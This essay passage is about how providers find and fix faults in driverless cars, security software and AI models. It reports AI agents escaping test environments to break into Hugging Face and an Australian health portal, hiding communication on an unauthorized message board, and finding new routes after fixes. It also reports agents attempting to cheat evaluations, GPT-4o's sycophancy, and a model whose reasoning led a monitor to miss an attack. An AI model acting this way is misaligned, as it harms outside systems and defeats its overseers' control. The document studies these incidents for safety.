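| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 11 November in California, then nationwide | Unfinished on 30 November 2026 | Cars are off the freeways |

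### Stalled cars in a blackout

In December 2025, a fire cut the power in parts of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. The company suspended service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). One emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, and cars waited in the road. The software in each car behaved as Waymo had intended, but there were too few agents to answer the requests in time.

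A queue of this kind can turn a small shortage into a long wait. Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer 200 requests a minute and normally receive 100. If a blackout raises the number to 300, the backlog grows by 100 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an agent. The waiting cars also block others, which may then need help too.

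A trial on a small part of the fleet would not have revealed this, because 5% of the cars would have sent only 5% of the requests. To test for it, an operator has to simulate the whole fleet needing help at once. Another company's cars would have met the same dark traffic signals, and would have kept moving only if they needed less help or had more staff supporting them. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could proceed with fewer requests for help.

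### What the crash rates show

These faults arose in a fleet that, by Waymo's count, has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The figure relies on Waymo's own mileage data and an estimate of how often people would have crashed under similar conditions. Outsiders can check the crashes more easily, because companies must report them to NHTSA.

A more independent analysis, in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), used federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. The crash rate can fall while accidents increase if mileage grows faster than accidents.

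If the comparison with human drivers is sound, a city that replaces human drivers with Waymo's cars will have far fewer serious injuries, even with the faults described above. This is a strong argument for the cars but a weaker one for centralized fleet learning, because good sensors, careful maps and software that can't get drunk or tired would lower the crash rate even if the company learned nothing after launch.

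A falling crash rate is closer to evidence of learning, but it can also fall because the company expands into easier neighbourhoods or because crash-reporting rules change. Serious crashes are too rare to show a reliable trend. If human drivers would have had 40 over the same distance, 95% fewer means two, and a drop from two to one the following year could easily be chance. A side-by-side trial of old and new software releases would be a better test. Comparing Waymo with human drivers also can't show whether several competing robotaxi designs would have improved faster.

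Crash rates also leave out most of the events in the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn lane closures, so neither raised its crash rate. A company that judged its releases only by crashes would have had no reason to fix either problem.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation.

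### When the operator withholds what it saw

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, handled its worst crash differently. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The California DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

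In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. This repair was comparatively quick, but regaining trust was harder. In 2024, the company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete reports and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The car's recordings had captured everything Cruise needed to correct the fault. But when the operator also controls what outsiders see, they can't judge the fault or the repair without its cooperation. Bus cameras and passengers' videos cover only part of what happens, but the operator can't edit them. Cruise's end was also an example of variation among designs, since one left the road while its rivals carried on. It left because the company had lost its permits and then its funding, and anything its software did better than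 the others' disappeared with it.

### Tesla's privately owned fleet

Tesla can send software to its customers' cars, but it does not control how customers drive or everything it learns from them. In December 2023, it recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because drivers could too easily misuse Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps a car in its lane. The remedy was an over-the-air update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

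In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation that had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It immediately opened a recall query into whether Tesla's update was adequate, and soon listed 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part. A repair could therefore reach every car but remain unused in many of them. Waymo doesn't have this problem, because no customer can change its cars' settings for school buses.

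Tesla also learned of a smaller share of its crashes. NHTSA found that the company mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had fired, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. An operator that learns of 18% of events waits more than five times as long for the third one. Tesla's large fleet can make up for this delay, but not for the bias in its data. Airbags often don't deploy when a car hits a pedestrian, so many of those crashes would still be missing if Tesla added more cars.

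In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires a driver's supervision. The complaints included cars that ran red lights, several of them at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. According to NHTSA, Tesla has since addressed the problem at that intersection. Drivers elsewhere benefit only if Tesla fixed the underlying cause, and an absence of further violations in Joppa wouldn't show whether it did.

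## Software and AI models patched by their provider

A Tesla owner can leave part of a repair switched off, and a driverless car has to park before it takes new software. Makers of security software for office computers often face neither limit. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack, and the company calls the copy on each machine a sensor. It regularly sends the sensors new descriptions of attackers' behaviour, so that they can detect a new method of attack without a new version of the program.

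### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

One of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate in Cybersecurity Dive. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template the company added in February 2024 to detect a new kind of attack. The template's definition listed 21 pieces of information for the sensor to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Earlier files caused no trouble because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never read it. The file of 19 July was the first to require a particular value there. The sensor tried to read an item that didn't exist, and because part of it runs inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

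CrowdStrike had tested the template, but all 12 of its automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st position. A separate program that checks each new file was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 items. Several earlier files had worked on customers' machines. The rule of three would have been misleading here, because it assumes that each trial has the same chance of revealing the fault, and none of these trials could have revealed it.

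The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but many of the others were already crashing and restarting in a loop. Falcon loads early in start-up, before ordinary programs, so that it can catch malicious software that also loads early. A computer with the bad file could therefore crash again before it could fetch a good one.

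Five days later, more than 97% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online, rising to about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These figures make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include machines that never failed.

CrowdStrike had not been releasing such files in stages, although staged rollout is best at catching this kind of fault. If the company had first sent the file to one in a thousand of the machines that later crashed, about 8,500 would have failed, and the failures would have been obvious within minutes. CrowdStrike has since added stages, with a waiting period between them, and lets customers choose when and where to install the files. A hospital can now keep some of its machines on an older file, but those machines will be later to detect new attacks.

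The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Customers of other security companies did not receive the file, so having multiple suppliers limited the damage in a way that CrowdStrike's quick withdrawal of the file could not.

### Ways to correct a deployed model

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can correct errors more easily than CrowdStrike can. It updates the servers, so a bad update cannot leave users' computers unable to receive the fix. The company can also change the model's behavior in several ways.

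The provider can add instructions to the *system prompt*, a text the model receives before each conversation. It can install a *filter*, a separate program that reads requests, answers or planned actions and blocks some of them. It can retrain the model, which changes the model's numerical parameters. It can also roll the model back to an earlier version or suspend it.

| Correction | Speed | What it can damage |
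|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hours, once the provider has the wording | Abilities that seem unrelated to the instruction |
| Filter | Blocks an action at once, but takes time to build and tune | Legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones |
| Retraining | Days in recent experiments, plus testing | Any ability that the tests don't cover |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Improvements that came with the same update |
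| Suspension | Minutes to hours | All the work that depends on the model |

Even a short instruction can have side effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

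Filters and instructions don't change the model's parameters, so they work only where the provider applies them. Retraining does change the parameters, so the correction applies wherever the retrained model runs, but its side effects are harder to predict.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good advice *sycophancy*.

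OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the automated evaluations before release generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style and did not name sycophancy. The company's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. It gave the users' ratings priority over the testers' unease and released the new version.

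A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers. They did, and adding a million users would only have measured that preference more precisely. User ratings may also have helped cause the fault, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the model's training signals. The update combined this with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

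OpenAI already regarded sycophancy as an error, so it was unrecognized only in the sense that nobody was measuring it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the company's written standard for its models has a section against sycophancy.

The repair was complete about five days after the release began. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI later admitted that it had said too little about the update in its release notes. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt and compared it with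 the one in use after the rollback, but outsiders had few official details to check the repair against.

By then, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Competing companies could not have removed a fault for so many people in a day, though they probably would not have introduced the same fault to all of them that quickly.

The rollback removed what the update had added, but the older version may have had a milder form of the same problem, since OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. Sycophancy was still common enough in 2026 for researchers to use it as a standard target for repairs.

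### Three faults in Claude

GPT-4o's fault was easy to notice once everyone had the update, but a fault that affects a small share of requests can stay hidden for weeks, even when the provider processes every request itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its AI model, Claude.

The first fault began on 5 August 2025 and sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes caused the software to discard the most probable next word.

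Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual level of dissatisfaction. Anthropic began investigating in late August. It deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing it everywhere two weeks later.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effect on an average score could be small. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, Claude normally gets 80% right, and a misdirected request lowers its chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, while random variation is typically about 1.3 points. The test would need 250,000 questions for the fall to be twice the typical random variation. If 16% of requests were misdirected, the expected fall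 would be 3.2 points, which 1,000 questions would probably reveal.

Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. A small group of users therefore got a run of bad answers, while most got none. Those users had much clearer evidence of the problem than the average score provided. An operator that sees every request can still miss such a pattern if it looks only at aggregate results.

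Engineers also could not simply read the conversations that had gone wrong. To protect users, Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its staff can see what users write, particularly if the user has not sent the conversation in as feedback. The company therefore had the records it needed, including the particulars that Hayek thought could not reach a central authority, but often couldn't open them without breaking its promise to users.

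Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each fault affected them differently. Users of the same model had different problems, which made the complaints more confusing. The variation also limited the damage, because the second and third faults did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. A provider's fleet can therefore have some variation that the provider did not intend, and differences between platforms can help engineers find a cause if they examine each platform separately.

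Something similar happened in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later step, so Claude kept losing its record of why it was doing things. The word limits followed in April. The company began to investigate complaints in early March, but neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. Some employees were using a different version, and an unrelated display change hid the memory bug in most sessions. The bug had also passed human and automated reviews.

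Users told Fortune (2026) that they had cancelled subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic reversed the reasoning change on 7 April and fixed the bug on 10 April. It had made the reasoning change deliberately, after its tests showed slightly less intelligence for much less delay, a trade-off it considered worthwhile. Its customers disagreed, and their complaints carried more weight because they could switch to other products.

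After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on live systems. The 2026 faults were in the program around the model, and Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were unaffected. The new evaluations may therefore have worked where the company ran them. In both years, though, customers noticed the problems weeks before the company could explain them.

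### Who noticed first in 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped an environment where the company was testing how well they could attack software, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

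Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorized message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and rebuilt the affected system. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed.

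One organization already had the information, just as the FAA had already had the controllers' warnings. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for dangerous plans, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its monitoring as of August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in late May came before that period, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on them.

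On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government did not detect the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

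OpenAI informed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after its own team had recorded it. It sent the message to an address for security tips from the public. Staff read it the next day, and it reached the prime minister's office eight days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

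Anthropic also found incidents by searching its records. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three cases, all during cybersecurity tests. The scan had left out some relevant transcripts. While collecting records for METR in August, staff found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

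All four tests came from the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. If Anthropic had used several partners, fewer tests might have had this mistake, and Anthropic could have compared them with the others.

| Event | Began | First to notice | When the provider identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | Users | After an investigation began in late August |
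| Claude Code's memory bug | 26 March 2026 | Users | By 10 April |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Access to the Australian portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI | By 12 August |
| Fourth Claude incident | January 2026 | Anthropic | August |

The cases suggest that outsiders and providers notice different faults. Outsiders noticed first when a fault interfered with something they were using or guarding. When the affected organization wasn't looking, only the provider had records that could reveal the event, and it found such events months later by searching for a kind of event it had recently learned to worry about. The list is incomplete because it can't include incidents that neither side noticed.

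### Pausing a whole class of models

Once it knew about the intrusion, OpenAI could act on far more than the agents involved. It began stopping the tests on 19 July. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards.

It also made rules for classes of models. Software must monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, whenever that model uses tools in this kind of training or in an evaluation. Such a rule covers models whose faults nobody has found yet. A group of independent companies could agree on a similar rule, but each would have to apply it itself.

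Under another new rule, which covers the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The FAA took the opposite approach with the 737 MAX and kept it flying until evidence linked the two crashes. OpenAI's rule will sometimes stop harmless work, but that matters little when the work is an experiment.

Pausing a model that millions of people depend on would be much more disruptive. Neither OpenAI's August pause nor the GPT-4o case shows how readily a provider would suspend a popular service. The August pause mainly delayed the company's own research and future products, and in the GPT-4o case it had an older version ready and users could keep working throughout.

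A pause also stops only the models of the company that orders it. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. These models could plausibly share the weakness, since different models often make correlated errors, and the danger would then continue despite the pause.

### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI (2026) reports that after the July intrusion it deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. It could do this because it held every copy. A publisher of open weights cannot do this to copies that others have already downloaded. The Marketing AI Institute made the same point about GPT-4o, which OpenAI could not have rolled back if the model had been open.

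A corrected release may still work well when the fault harms the person running the model, because that person has a reason to install it. It works badly when the fault harms other people, because someone who wants help with a break-in will keep the old version that provides it.

Open weights also remove some of the risks of central control. Hugging Face used open models that it ran itself to reconstruct the July intrusion, and OpenAI could not have changed or suspended them. A bad update from the publisher does not reach downloaded copies, so a mistake like the one in GPT-4o would affect only those who chose to install it.

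AI agents can also help users repair an open model themselves, as researchers showed in 2026 with small models they had not built.

### Repairs designed by AI agents

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), part of an Anthropic research programme, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain other models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of *jailbreak*, a request worded to get round a model's safety training. The August study tested ten failures, including deception, invented facts, privacy violations and cheating on the assigned goal.

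The target models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on several public tests of that failure, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again.

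The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model is truthful in 40% of cases before training and 85% afterwards, training has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap. The score for each failure was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so an agent gained little by improving on some tests and neglecting another.

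Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For deception, the average over several runs was 85%, compared with an average of 20% for proposals by six human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

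The leading method for each failure also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that improved only one test did not carry over in this way. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did not just fit the tests, although the unseen tests covered the same ten failures.

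The retrained models scored lower on following exact instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if training had no effect on this ability, the probability of all ten scores falling would be only about 1 in 200, even allowing for some of the repairs having started from the same model. Researchers rejected a method if it clearly damaged this ability, general knowledge or mathematics, but a score usually had to fall by 11 to 13 points before a method failed. A provider that installed all ten repairs could end up with a model that is safer but worse at doing what people ask.

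Sharing results seems to have helped the agents in this study, even if it narrowed their search. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same published technique, yet scores kept improving. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the closed fraction fell from 23% to 17%, though they ran each version only once. In a further experiment, they accepted only unusual methods, which gave a better repair for power seeking but a worse one for sycophancy in later audits by an AI system that acts out difficult conversations. Sharing may have helped because each agent could measure a new method within about an hour and had little reason to give up on a good idea after one unlucky result.

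One experiment came closer to a provider's real task. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same audit that produced these figures, so they probably overstate the repair's success somewhat.

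Monitoring software found that the agents attempted to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most attempts involved training the same model again in the hope of a higher score by chance, and none produced a method that the researchers reported as the best.

People had chosen the ten failures and the tests before the agents began. The study therefore measured how well agents can repair and test, but left out the need to notice that something is wrong, which delayed the providers in the cases above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a test for a failure, the agents have nothing to improve. The researchers also did not check whether the repairs would survive the long further training that a commercial model normally receives.

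### Faults that return or move

A provider can remove a fault most reliably when an update introduced it and the old version still works. A temporary repair that nobody fully understands can cause problems later, as Claude's third fault shows. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally discarded the most probable next word, and added code to work around the problem. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to two calculations that used different levels of precision. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary by then. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, and removing it exposed users to that bug.

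The workaround had been in place for eight months when Anthropic removed it. Removing it was dangerous because engineers by then believed they knew everything it was doing.

A fault in an AI agent can also return after a fix because the agent may look for a way around it. A self-driving car that misjudges flood water does not look for another flooded street when the company closes off the first. When OpenAI rebuilt its system in early July, it cleared the message board and closed the agents' known route to the internet. By 8 July, the agents had found other ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

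OpenAI's investigation suggests that the agents kept trying because closing a route left them with the same impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. The company is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task seems impossible, which may make them search less for other routes.

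Instructions and other protections around a model can also greatly affect how it behaves. In a later test based on the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack its systems could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The July tests had run without them. A provider that relies on such protections has to apply them to every copy, including those that only its own researchers use.

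Anthropic tested how far its newer models still behave like those in its incidents, using a simulated task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried the company most, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two later models did so in about 30%. Anthropic found no single cause for the original behaviour, though it thinks changes in training explain the improvement. Its audits before release had not shown how serious the problem was.

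The 30% figure is hard to apply to the real world because the later models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 had said the same in the real incident, but it was wrong. When Anthropic later ran one of its new monitors on the record of that incident, Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation too, and it did not raise an alarm.
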